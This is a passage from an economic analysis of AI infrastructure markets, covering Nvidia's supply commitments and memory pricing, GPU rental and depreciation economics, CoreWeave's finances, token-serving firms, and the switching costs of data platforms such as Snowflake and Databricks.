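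About $203 billion of the supply commitments fall in the year to January 2028, so Nvidia has evidently promised to buy most of the parts it would need to meet its sales forecast for that year. If its revenue in the current quarter is about $130 billion, the forecast growth of 75% would raise revenue to roughly $740 billion next year. At the gross margin of 72–73% that Kress forecast in August, the direct costs would be $200–208 billion, close to the amount committed. The comparison is approximate, because some commitments pay for capacity rather than parts, and Nvidia also holds inventory.

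### When memory is scarcer than the chip

A component maker gains bargaining power when its part limits how many chips anyone can sell. Suppose an accelerator sells for $100 and all its parts except memory cost $15. The designer can't sell the accelerator without memory, so it would rather pay up to $85 for the memory than go without. Competition between memory makers would normally keep the price far below that. In a shortage, memory makers don't need to undercut each other, and designers bid up the price.

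A designer with a more valuable chip can bid more for memory. If a rival's accelerator needs the same parts as Nvidia's but sells for only $70, the rival can pay at most $55 for memory. Nvidia could outbid it at $56 and still keep $29 per accelerator. Google is harder to outbid, because if one of its TPUs does the same work as an Nvidia chip that would cost Google $100, the memory is worth as much to Google as to Nvidia. Memory makers don't simply sell to the highest bidder, though, and they have reason to keep several large customers.

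Higher memory prices are already reducing Nvidia's profit margin. Kress said in August that they had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, then recover slightly as Nvidia's own price increases took effect. On annual revenue of $740 billion, each percentage point of margin is worth $7.4 billion. The margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, above the 74% she had predicted, so Nvidia may lose less than she forecast.

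Apple has less protection. Its gross margin was 47.9% in the September quarter, down from 50.1% three months earlier, and it forecast 45–46% for December. Scott reports that memory accounted for more than the whole drop, after adjusting for tariff refunds. Apple competes with Nvidia for memory because HBM and ordinary memory are made from the same kind of wafer. HBM needs about three times as much wafer per bit, so each bit of HBM displaces about three bits of ordinary memory.

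The floor prices could let memory makers keep some of this bargaining power after the shortage ends. Micron says that even at the floor, its gross margin would be well above its previous peak of about 61%, in 2018. S&P Global (2026) reports that the contracts guarantee at least $100 billion in legally enforceable revenue. Sandisk, which makes flash memory, disclosed a $42 billion minimum from three contracts in its quarterly filing, according to MarketBeat's *Sandisk Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

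The guaranteed prices are much lower than today's. If Micron's floor gives it a 65% margin, the floor price is 2.9 times the direct cost. At the 84.9% margin Micron reported in June, the price was 6.6 times the cost. Prices could therefore fall by more than half before reaching the floor. Micron's $100 billion is less than two quarters of revenue at its current rate, though the contracts run for more than four years. They cover only about 20% of its ordinary and high-bandwidth memory and a third of its flash memory.

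### How long the shortage could last

Nvidia's experience gives some support to Huang's view that every chip bottleneck clears within two or three years. A few years ago the scarce input was CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method. Huang told Patel that the industry "swarmed" the problem for two years, doubling capacity several times, and that supply was now in fairly good shape. The new agreements with Kinsus and SPIL also fit his timetable, since both should deliver their extra capacity within three years of signing.

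Memory makers expect their shortage to last longer. Micron said in June that supply would improve gradually in 2028, but it couldn't tell when supply would catch up with demand. SK Hynix expects shortages through 2030. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade.

Both sides can be right, because new factories may not end the shortage. Micron expected the industry's shipments of DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, to grow by a little over 20% in 2026. Even at 25% a year, supply would take about three years to double, while Nvidia's customers wanted to double their purchases in one year. AI uses only part of the world's DRAM, and phone and computer makers can cut back, leaving more for AI, but a factory that opens on schedule in 2028 may still be too small to meet demand by then.

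The long contracts are weaker evidence of a long shortage than they look. A memory maker certain that prices would rise until 2030 would do better selling at the market price every quarter. Micron accepted a maximum price in return for a minimum price, which makes sense for a company that thinks prices might collapse. It has good reason to worry, having lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, after the last boom.

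### Nvidia's contracts as a moat

Nvidia's reserved supply is mostly a source of scarcity rent, the extra profit a company can earn while supply is short. For example, a buyer might have a memory contract with a price ceiling of $10 and a floor of $4. If a shortage raises the market price to $14, the buyer pays $4 less than a newcomer, but if a glut lowers it to $3, the buyer pays $1 more. The terms of Nvidia's memory contracts aren't public, but its shrinking margin suggests that they do more to guarantee supply than to guarantee a low price.

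Rich rivals can also sign contracts. Fortune reports that four of Micron's 16 contracts are with large hyperscalers, the kind of customer most likely to develop its own accelerators. A startup probably can't put up billions of dollars in deposits, so the contracts keep out small companies much better than they keep out Google or Amazon.

Nvidia may have a more durable advantage in getting suppliers to prepare before a shortage becomes obvious. Huang calls this "prefetching the bottlenecks" and cites investments in optical components made years before Nvidia needed them in volume. If another part becomes scarce in 2029, Nvidia could again be supplied first. But suppliers prioritize Nvidia because they expect its chips to sell, so the advantage would weaken if customers moved to TPUs.

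Control of electric power could last longer than control of parts. In August Nvidia announced that it had secured land, power and buildings at a campus in Portsmouth, Ohio, that will exclusively host its hardware. OpenAI will use the first phase, which is for 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia expects the site to go through several generations of chips over 20 years. If the exclusivity lasts that long, even a better rival chip couldn't go into those buildings. But this is only one campus, and hyperscalers control many of their own.

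ASML and TSMC have stronger moats than the memory makers, because their customers would have few alternatives even if supply were plentiful. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers could use it in volume production, and its old competitors Nikon and Canon still don't sell EUV machines. Samsung and Intel have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to catch TSMC. Micron now earns a far higher gross margin than ASML, which earned a little over 50% in 2025, but Micron's customers will be able to choose among three suppliers once there is enough memory to go around.

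### When demand falls short

A company that commits to parts in advance has to pay for them even if demand falls. Suppose a chip designer expects to sell a million accelerators a year and commits to two years of parts, at $10,000 per accelerator. Demand then falls by a third, so the company sells 1.33 million accelerators over the two years and is left with $6.7 billion of parts for the other 667,000. If a newer generation has come out and the old parts are worth only a quarter of what they cost, accounting rules require a $5 billion write-down.

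| Result over two years | Designer charging $40,000 | Designer charging $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53.3 billion | $26.7 billion |
| Cost of parts used | $13.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Write-down | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Gross profit | $35.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 66% | 31% |
| Planned gross margin | 75% | 50% |

The same mistake costs the designer with lower prices more than a third of its remaining gross profit, compared with only an eighth for the designer with higher prices. Nvidia's high margins therefore let it make commitments that would be reckless for a rival with AMD's prices. Nvidia would lose much more from the missed sales than from the write-down.

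Cisco, which makes networking equipment, ordered parts far in advance during the internet boom because they were scarce. In the quarter to April 2001, its sales fell 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote down $2.25 billion of excess inventory.

Nvidia's more recent inventory charge came from a government decision instead of a slump. In April 2025 the United States began to require a license for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Game Industry Library (2025) gives Nvidia's total inventory provisions for the first nine months of that financial year as $3.6 billion, up from $876 million a year earlier. Large orders from China had not arrived by the autumn, when quarterly H20 sales were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift. Demand for accelerators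 was strong elsewhere, but few customers wanted one with deliberately reduced performance.

Unused memory is easier to redirect, since Nvidia can put it in a later product or perhaps sell it, unless a general glut has made it cheap. Nvidia would bear the first loss because its customers can mostly cancel without penalty, as The Primer Desk points out. If a third of the $203 billion due in the year to January 2028 proved unnecessary, Nvidia would have $68 billion of surplus parts and capacity, compared with an operating profit of $77.5 billion last quarter. Some of that surplus could appear without a fall in demand, because customers would have nowhere to install the chips if enough data centers were still waiting for transformers.

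## Renting out computing power

Most companies that use accelerators rent them from a cloud provider. The provider buys its chips at prices that include Nvidia's high margins, then competes with other providers renting out the same models. Its profit depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful and how long the chip shortage lasts.

### What the customer rents

An hour on an H100 is much the same from any cloud provider, so a startup running a small model on a few chips can move to whichever is cheapest that week. Companies such as Ornn and Silicon Data publish price indexes for chip-hours, as others do for oil.

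Large training runs are harder to move, because one failed GPU usually stops all the others. Meta reported in 2024 that training its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If a cluster of 16,000 chips costs $2.50 per chip-hour and each of eight daily failures wastes half an hour, the customer loses $160,000 of its $960,000 daily bill. A cloud provider that repaired faults twice as fast would save the customer $80,000 a day, so it could charge about 8% more.

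A cloud provider with working chips today can also charge more than one that promises them for next year, as Anthropic found with its short-term contracts. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but only about 1.7 gigawatts running, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

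Hospitals, banks and governments often can't use a cloud that lacks security approvals such as FedRAMP, the American government's review of cloud services. The approvals take time, but any serious company can get them.

Bundled services are harder to match. Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes discounts of 15% to 45% for customers who commit to a minimum amount of spending for one or three years. Suppose a company gets a 30% discount on services with a list price of $10 million, of which accelerators make up $3 million. Renting the accelerators from a neocloud for $1.5 million instead would save the company $600,000. But if its discount on the remaining services then fell to 20%, it would pay $700,000 more for them, plus any fees for moving its data.

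### The cost of an accelerator-hour

A cloud recovers the cost of a chip only from the hours it rents out:

capital cost per rented hour = purchase cost ÷ (years of use × 8,760 × share of hours rented).

If a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and customers rent it 80% of the time, the capital cost per rented hour is $1.14 over five years or $1.90 over three. If they rent it only 60% of the time, the five-year cost rises to $1.52.

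Suppose power, space and staff add $0.50 per rented hour. The cloud provider also pays interest. If it borrows the full $40,000 and repays it evenly over the chip's life, it owes about $20,000 on average, so each percentage point of interest adds roughly three cents an hour.

| Interest rate | Total cost per hour over five years | Total cost per hour over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.78 | $2.55 |
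| 8% | $1.87 | $2.63 |
| 15% | $2.07 | $2.83 |

With rent at $2.25 an hour and interest at 8%, the cloud provider makes a profit of 38 cents an hour if the chip lasts five years and loses 38 cents an hour if it lasts three.

Chips rarely stop earning money all at once, though. More often, newer chips push down the rent on older ones. If the rent starts at $3.00 and falls 10% a year, the chip brings in about $68,600 over five years after running costs. That covers its price and about $8,000 of interest, and leaves $20,600. If the rent falls 30% a year, the chip brings in about $40,800 and the cloud provider loses money, even if the chip never fails.

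### The dispute over depreciation

A cloud provider has to decide how many years to depreciate its chips over before anyone knows how rental prices will change. In 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave generally spread the cost of servers over about six years. Amazon had recently shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. A $40,000 chip depreciates by $6,667 a year over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. If a provider assumes six years but the chip is worthless after three, it overstates its profit by $6,667 a year and then has to write off the remaining $20,000.

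In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits in this way. Rents for the four-year-old H100 have so far been evidence against his claim. They rose 22% in the month to 7 September 2026, according to Ornn data reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). CoreWeave's managers said its Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and its older Ampere chips were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020, so some of the Ampere chips are probably close to the end of the six years that Burry considers too long.

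Rental prices are rough evidence. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of the H100's rent that diverge in the same month. For the newer B200, CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) also uses Ornn's figures, which show a much larger rise in rent than SemiAnalysis's index does.

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Measure | Rent per hour |
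|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Early August | Ornn | $2.69 |
| H100 | 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 |
| H100 | Mid-October | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 |
| H100 | Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| B200 | 7 September | Ornn | $6.75 |
| B200 | Early December | Ornn | $8.92 |

The two October figures differ by 79 cents an hour. In the example above, changing the chip's life from three years to five changes its cost by 76 cents. An analyst's choice of price index can therefore matter as much as the disputed assumption about how long a chip lasts.

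The bigger problem is that all these prices come from a shortage. Customers are renting H100s partly because they can't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips. In September an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200. If plentiful supply pushed the rent of a new chip down to its full cost of $1.87 an hour, and an old chip still rented for half as much, the old one would bring in about 93 cents an hour. That is roughly $3,000 a year after running costs, compared with $8,000 a year in depreciation over five years. The chip would still be worth running, but its owner would have been wrong to expect it to pay for itself. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts strongly against the claim that chips wear out or become useless in three years, but it is a much weaker guide to what a five-year-old chip will earn in a normal market.

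### CoreWeave's profits and debts

CFi.CN reports that a cloud can recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. Rented at $8.92 an hour, the $40,000 chip in the example would pay for itself in about eight months. It is therefore surprising that CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, loses money.

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier. It had an operating income of $207 million but an interest expense of $846 million, so it made a net loss of $709 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

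CoreWeave can be renting out very little of its computing power at $8.92 an hour. It had about 1.6 gigawatts running on average during the quarter, so it took in roughly $1.04 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. If a B200 with its share of servers and cooling needs two kilowatts, that is about $2.07 per chip-hour. Some of the capacity was probably not yet earning anything, and some of the chips are older and cheaper. Even so, the gap suggests that most of the revenue comes from long contracts at well below today's spot prices.

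The same contracts give CoreWeave a backlog of $132.5 billion, about nine years of revenue at the current rate. It can't collect that money until it has power, installs the chips and gets the customer to accept them. Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue and profit but not for the power it expects to have running by the end of the year, so the improvement comes from prices and the mix of contracts. The company said it had raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. A 10% lower average price would have cut revenue by $366 million, more than its whole operating income.

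CoreWeave owes $46.9 billion. Its annualized quarterly operating income is less than 2% of that, while the debt costs an average of 7.9% a year. Much of the money has gone into sites that aren't open yet, so the return should improve. For now it is far below the cost of capital, so CoreWeave doesn't have a moat by the usual definition, however long its order book is.

CoreWeave gets most of its business from a few customers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. In 2025 CoreWeave signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta, which together equaled about two-thirds of its backlog that September. These customers have a lot of bargaining power, and Microsoft and Meta can build data centers themselves.

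Dependence on big customers also has an advantage, since lenders will accept their promises as security, which can let a company borrow at lower rates than its own credit would allow. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, attribute the roughly 7% interest on most of CoreWeave's debt to its customers' credit ratings. Investors who rely on CoreWeave itself to repay them want much more. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that yields on some of its bonds had topped 16%. CoreWeave is planning another loan backed by contracts, which early talks suggested would yield 7% to 7.5%. It also expects customers to pay about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

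### What the hyperscalers have

Activant Capital puts the hyperscalers' share of the computing market at about 70% and attributes it partly to scale. A bigger cloud provider buys equipment and energy more cheaply and uses some of the savings to lower prices and attract more customers, which makes it harder for a small rival to break even. Amazon had cut its cloud prices 42 times by spring 2014.

Activant Capital's own comparison shows that size alone doesn't determine profitability. Google's cloud division only broke even in 2023, when its annual revenue was around $30 billion. Amazon's had a 28% operating margin at that size in 2018. The most likely explanation is timing, because Google had to win customers from two larger clouds that had already cut their prices.

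Scale helps less with renting out Nvidia's chips, because a neocloud installs the same racks as a hyperscaler. Borrowing costs matter more. Rike and Buchanan compare two clouds that borrow at 7% and 15% interest, a difference of $80 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Over five years, the higher rate adds 23 cents an hour, or 12%, to the total cost of the $40,000 chip. Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction with cash from their other businesses, and lenders charge them less interest on the rest.

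Large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon can also install their own accelerators, and they have a wider range of customers than CoreWeave. If rental demand dropped, Google could use its chips for search and advertising and Amazon could use its chips for its retail business, while CoreWeave would have to find other customers.

### Why Nvidia backs its customers

Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, CFi.CN reports. It also invests in neoclouds. In 2025 it agreed to buy, until 2032, the computing power that CoreWeave couldn't rent to anyone else, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave expects to get most of its capital for 2027 from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

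Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion with Nvidia's guarantee and spends $700 million of it on Nvidia's equipment. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia makes $525 million in gross profit. If the neocloud has a one-in-five chance of defaulting, and lenders would then recover 40% of the loan, the guarantee costs Nvidia $120 million on average. The guarantee is a good deal for Nvidia if the neocloud couldn't have bought the equipment without it.

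But in a shortage Nvidia could have sold the same chips to Microsoft. It then pays $120 million to have a different customer, which can still be worth it because Nvidia already depends on a few hyperscalers that can use their own chips to bargain for lower prices. A neocloud can't design its own accelerator, and its tenants keep writing software for CUDA. On the same assumptions about defaults, the full $118 billion of guarantees would cost about $14 billion. At Nvidia's current sales, a 1% difference in prices is worth $4.6 billion a year, so to cover that cost, having more buyers would only need to keep prices 3% higher for one year, or 1% higher for three.

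This calculation is weak because neoclouds would default together, when demand for computing fell and Nvidia was already stuck with parts it had promised to buy. If lenders called on every guarantee and recovered 40%, Nvidia would lose about $71 billion, almost as much as its operating profit in one quarter. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, lent billions of dollars to new phone companies in the late 1990s so they could buy its products, and took heavy losses when many of them failed.

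### Selling tokens instead of hours

Together AI and Fireworks mostly run open-weight models and charge by the token, so customers don't have to manage accelerators. Both have passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). Fireworks says it processes more than 25 trillion tokens a day. Those figures imply that Fireworks earns about 11 cents per million tokens, so it has to produce them very cheaply.

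Batching, or serving many users at once, is the main way to lower the cost per token. To produce a token, an accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so it can read 100 gigabytes of weights 80 times a second, which limits a single user to at most 80 tokens a second. If the chip costs $3 an hour, that comes to $10.42 per million tokens. With 64 users, the chip can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the weights, and the cost falls to about 16 cents per million. Real savings are smaller, since each user's conversation also takes up memory and large batches make everyone wait longer.

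A company that runs an open model for its own staff may rarely have 64 requests at once. A token seller can fill its batches by combining traffic from many customers, so it benefits from scale. The benefit shrinks once the batches are full, which leaves room for several large sellers.

Other improvements come from software. The serving engine vLLM divides memory into small blocks, which raises output by two to four times on popular models. SGLang saves text it has already processed, such as instructions that appear at the start of every request. Its developers measured gains of up to 6.4 times when requests shared a lot of text. Both engines are open source, so every competitor can get these gains.

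Better kernels give a more exclusive advantage, but it doesn't last long. On the H100, the third version of FlashAttention reached 60% of the chip's theoretical peak on long texts, compared with 32% for Nvidia's cuDNN library. On Blackwell, the next version reached 72% compared with cuDNN's 55%, but Nvidia soon adopted the same techniques and caught up. Based on interviews, Activant Capital estimates that a token seller's private software has an advantage of about 10% over open software on unmodified models, and a larger one on customized models. The firm expects AI-written kernels to eliminate independent sellers' lead in 18 to 24 months.

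Microsoft added Fireworks to its own AI platform in March 2026, although the service lacked FedRAMP coverage and some of Microsoft's other usual protections. Activant Capital takes this as proof that Fireworks's performance was well ahead, because Microsoft wouldn't compromise on compliance for a small gain. That may be too generous, since this was a preview, and cloud companies often release previews before approvals are finished. Microsoft also kept the billing and the customer relationship.

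Token sellers are adding training tools because a customized model is harder to move. Fireworks says more than 95% of its tokens come from models that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data. As of August, it didn't let customers export the resulting weights, so a customer who left would have to repeat the training elsewhere. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained its Composer 2 model on Fireworks and runs it there.

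Reinforcement learning gives customers another reason to train and serve in one place. The model repeatedly produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training software uses the scores to update the model's weights. If the serving software rounds numbers differently from the training software, the model learns from slightly wrong information and the run can fail. CoreWeave entered this business in 2025 by acquiring Weights & Biases, whose software tracks training experiments, and OpenPipe, which helps companies train agents with reinforcement learning.

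Fireworks' competitors already offer ways to avoid lock-in. Baseten lets customers keep their weights and code, and Together's reinforcement-learning tools use an open framework that lets customers move their weights elsewhere. Fireworks' own lock-in is therefore partly a policy, which the company might have to drop if enough customers objected.

These companies also face rising costs and falling prices. GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that paid use of large models rose 79% that month but the average price per token fell 39%, so spending grew only 8%. Some of that price drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models. If a token seller spends 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on accelerators,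 a 30% rise in rents and a 20% fall in its prices would reduce its margin from 40% to 2.5%. To get back to 40%, it would need about 63% more tokens from each chip, and its rivals would be looking for the same gains.

### If chips become plentiful

There were early signs of a surplus at the end of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centers, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Price indexes hadn't shown a lasting fall by early December, so these may be isolated cases.

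In a real glut, rents would fall towards cost, and the clouds with the cheapest capital would last longest. At a rent of $1.90 an hour, a cloud that borrows at 5% would make 12 cents an hour on the $40,000 chip, while one that borrows at 15% would lose 17 cents. Cheaper capital gives Google and Amazon an advantage over CoreWeave, but not over each other. The hyperscalers' bundled services would also keep their value, because companies' reasons for keeping their databases and security tools in one place don't depend on the supply of GPUs.

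If rents halved, CoreWeave would lose the premium on its short-term rentals but keep its long contracts. The value of those contracts would depend on whether customers honored them when the same computing was cheaper elsewhere. Meta could certainly pay, but an AI startup that had rented too much might not be able to, which makes prepayments more valuable to CoreWeave than their size suggests. CoreWeave's skill at running big clusters would still be worth something, but if it justifies a premium of about 8%, that premium would bring in much less money at the lower rents.

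Token sellers would pay less for accelerators, but so would their competitors, and most of the savings would probably go to customers. Fireworks would be in a better position than a company serving unmodified models, as long as its customers keep their weights on its platform.

Nvidia could also produce more chips than data centers can install, a possibility CFi.CN raises. Chip prices might then fall while rents stayed high, and the profit would go to companies with powered data centers. CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts of connected power would become more valuable, but the other 2.9 gigawatts it has contracted for would be worth little until they were connected to the grid.

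## Data platforms and the cost of leaving them

Snowflake and its main competitor, Databricks, sell data platforms, which companies use to combine and analyze records from many separate systems. Any advantage these suppliers have over their customers comes from the time and money it takes to leave. A bank that has spent eight years building its reports on Snowflake would probably need a year or more to move, even though it owns all the data, whereas a startup that rents a few accelerators can change suppliers in a week.

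### What a data platform does

Suppose a supermarket chain wants an AI assistant to tell each store manager what is likely to run out tomorrow. Pipelines, programs that copy and clean data on a schedule, bring in sales data from the tills and delivery data from the warehouses. The data platform stores the results as tables, or reads them where the chain already keeps them. A catalog records what each table contains and who may see it. When a manager asks a question, an AI model turns it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The platform's query engine runs the SQL on the tables the manager may see, and the model explains the answer.

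Both companies charge mainly for the computing that customers use. Ron Gabrisko, Databricks' chief revenue officer, shares Larry Ellison's view that AI models are becoming interchangeable. According to 许's *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR*, Gabrisko expects a company's data, permissions and business definitions to last much longer. These belong to the customer, so Databricks can profit from their durability only if they are hard to move elsewhere.

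### Moving one petabyte

Cloud companies charge an egress fee when data leaves their networks. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists a price of $0.09 per gigabyte for the first paid tier in Virginia and $0.12 in Singapore. At the Virginia rate, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $90,000, or less with a volume discount.

The other costs depend on what the company has built. In this invented example, the company pays $4 million a year for its platform and $1,000 a day for an engineer.

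| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer fee | 1 million gigabytes at $0.09 | $0.09 million |
| Rewriting pipelines and queries | 2,000 of them, two days each | $4.0 million |
| Rebuilding permissions | 500 days of engineering | $0.5 million |
| Retraining | 1,000 employees for two days, at $500 a day | $1.0 million |
| Running both platforms | Six months | $2.0 million |
| Downtime | Two days without reports, at $250,000 a day | $0.5 million |
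| Total | | $8.1 million |

The transfer fee is about 1% of the total. Rewriting costs far more because each platform has its own dialect of SQL and can treat dates or blank values differently. Engineers have to check that the new reports give the same numbers as the old ones, so the company pays for both platforms for six months. If the new platform is 25% cheaper, the company saves $1 million a year and recovers the cost of switching in about eight years.

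Many companies would pay no transfer fee. Google, Amazon and Microsoft said in early 2024 that they would waive it for customers leaving their clouds. A company can also move from Snowflake to Databricks without its data leaving Amazon's cloud, since both platforms run there.

The fee matters more to a company with a lot of data and few programs. At the same price, 90 petabytes of video would cost $8.1 million to move, as much as everything in the table. The fee also matters to a company that splits its work between two clouds, because the company pays it each time it moves data between them. Copying a petabyte from one to the other every month would cost $1.08 million a year.

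AI is reducing the biggest cost of leaving a data platform. 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a record of Snowflake's December results call, reports that the networking company Cisco moved 1.2 petabytes to Snowflake a year ahead of schedule using CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent. Customers used Snowflake's AI tools in 55% of migrations that quarter, up from 43% the quarter before. If such tools cut the example company's rewriting by three-quarters and halved its time on two platforms, its total cost would fall to $4.1 million, which it would recover in about four years.

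Snowflake reports these migrations as good news because the customers are moving to its platform, but the same kind of agent can help them leave. Snowflake and Databricks are each making it easier for customers to leave the other. Snowflake, for example, also sells a tool for moving pipelines from Spark, the open-source engine that Databricks' founders created, with fewer code changes.

### Open table formats

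Older data warehouses stored tables in formats that only their own software could read. Apache Iceberg, which engineers at Netflix began in 2017, is a public specification for tables that many engines can share. The data sits in ordinary files in cloud storage, often in the customer's own account. Separate metadata files list the data files in the current table and describe its columns. To change the table, an engine writes new data files and a new metadata file, and the catalog then switches its pointer to the new metadata file.

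Storage and the query engine therefore no longer have to come from the same supplier. A company with Iceberg tables can try a second engine in the same cloud region without copying its petabyte of data, and it can move one pipeline at a time. In the example, it would pay no transfer fee, and running both platforms might cost $0.5 million instead of $2 million, because only the pipelines being moved would run twice. These savings would cut the total by a fifth, to $6.5 million. The company would still spend $4 million rewriting its programs, because Iceberg standardizes only the tables they use.

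Iceberg probably affects prices more than how many customers leave. If one nightly job makes up 20% of a customer's bill, the customer can threaten to move just that job, which might take a few weeks of work. Losing the storage itself is a smaller risk for Snowflake, whose managers said in 2024 that storage brought in only about a tenth of revenue.

### How the platforms keep customers

Two engines that change the same Iceberg table have to use the same catalog, or one may overwrite the other's work. Controlling the catalog therefore helps a vendor keep its customers, and Databricks and Snowflake have both invested in catalogs. In June 2024 Databricks agreed to buy Tabular, a startup founded by Iceberg's creators, and released an open-source version of its Unity Catalog. Snowflake announced an open catalog, Polaris, the same month and later donated it to the Apache Software Foundation.

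Customers can move a list of tables fairly easily, but permissions are harder to move. A hospital might have a rule that nurses can see only the patients on their own ward. The rule works only if the engine that reads the table enforces it, and an outside engine that opens the files directly may not apply it. A hospital whose auditors have approved one platform's controls has a good reason to keep its queries there, even if its tables are in an open format.

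A customer that uses AI agents would also have to move its business definitions when it changes data platforms. If the finance department counts an "active customer" as someone who bought something in the past 90 days, an agent has to use that definition too. Snowflake stores such definitions for its customers, and 金融界 describes a newer feature, Cortex Sense, that infers definitions nobody has written down. Written definitions needn't tie a customer to one supplier, and Snowflake and several partners began work on a shared format for them in 2025. Inferred definitions could be harder to move, because the customer may not know what they are.

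Snowflake's agents are also reaching employees who had never used the platform. People who use only CoWork, its assistant for business staff, made up 21% of user growth in the quarter to October 2026, compared with 5% in the previous quarter. The travel company Flix replaced a whole set of business software with CoWork. If Flix leaves Snowflake, it will also have to find substitutes for those tools.

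Snowflake also has a network effect, since 44% of its customers share data with at least one other customer. Bloomberg began selling 32 data products through Snowflake's marketplace during the quarter. The effect is probably weak, because Bloomberg also sells data through other channels and Databricks has an open protocol for sharing tables with people on other platforms.

### Retention and growth

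Snowflake publishes its net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spent in the latest year with what the same group spent the year before.

| Quarter ending | Product revenue growth | Net revenue retention | Contracted backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 115% | 162% | $0.93 billion |
| October 2025 | 29% | 125% | $7.88 billion |
| July 2026 | 37% | 126% | $9.00 billion |
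| October 2026 | 45% | 129% | $9.57 billion |

The 2020 figures come from a correction Snowflake issued to its results. The next two rows come from Snowflake (2025) and Snowflake (2026). The last row combines 金融界's retention figure with the backlog reported in *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (Wheatley, 2026).

A retention rate of 129% is weaker evidence of switching costs than it looks, because it combines the spending lost when customers leave with the increased spending of those who stay. Snowflake would report about the same rate if every customer stayed and spent 29% more, or if customers accounting for a tenth of spending left and the rest spent 43% more. Demand for AI has raised spending since 2025, and customers might be spending more simply because they like the product.

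The backlog suggests that these customers stay for reasons other than their contracts. It grew 21% in the year to October 2026, less than half as fast as revenue. At the revenue rate of each date, it equaled about 20 months of revenue at the start of that year and between 16 and 17 months at the end. Usage is growing faster than commitments, although Snowflake did sign its largest three-year contract, worth $100 million a year.

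Databricks is growing faster still, but it is a private company and publishes less. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, had called 2026 a terrible year to go public, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*. Databricks (2026) announced in August that its annualized revenue had passed $7 billion, up more than 80% in a year. In February it had reported net retention above 140%, but it gave no retention figure in August.

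Retention hasn't yet made Snowflake profitable. It lost $229 million in the October quarter on revenue of $1.74 billion. Before share-based pay and some other costs, its operating margin was 17%. Its adjusted gross margin on product revenue fell from 76% to 72.6% in a year, and managers blamed AI work, which earns less than ordinary queries. When a customer uses an agent, Snowflake pays for a model as well as computing. The company hopes to recover some of the margin by negotiating with model labs and cloud companies and by running open models on its own GPUs. Ghodsi has said Databricks' gross margin will fall too. Both companies may keep their customers and still pay much of their new AI revenue to suppliers.

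### Vector databases

Investors valued Pinecone at $750 million in 2023, early in the AI boom. It sells a vector database, which helps an AI application find relevant text. A model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The application also converts the user's question into a vector, and the database finds the passages whose vectors are most similar for a language model to read.

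General databases soon offered the same function. Pgvector, a free extension for the popular open-source database PostgreSQL, could store vectors, and in August 2023 its developers added a fast search method that others had published years earlier. By the end of 2024, MongoDB, Oracle, Snowflake and Databricks had vector search too. Their customers already kept documents and permissions in those systems, so adding a specialized database meant maintaining a second copy of the data, a pipeline to keep it current and another set of permissions.

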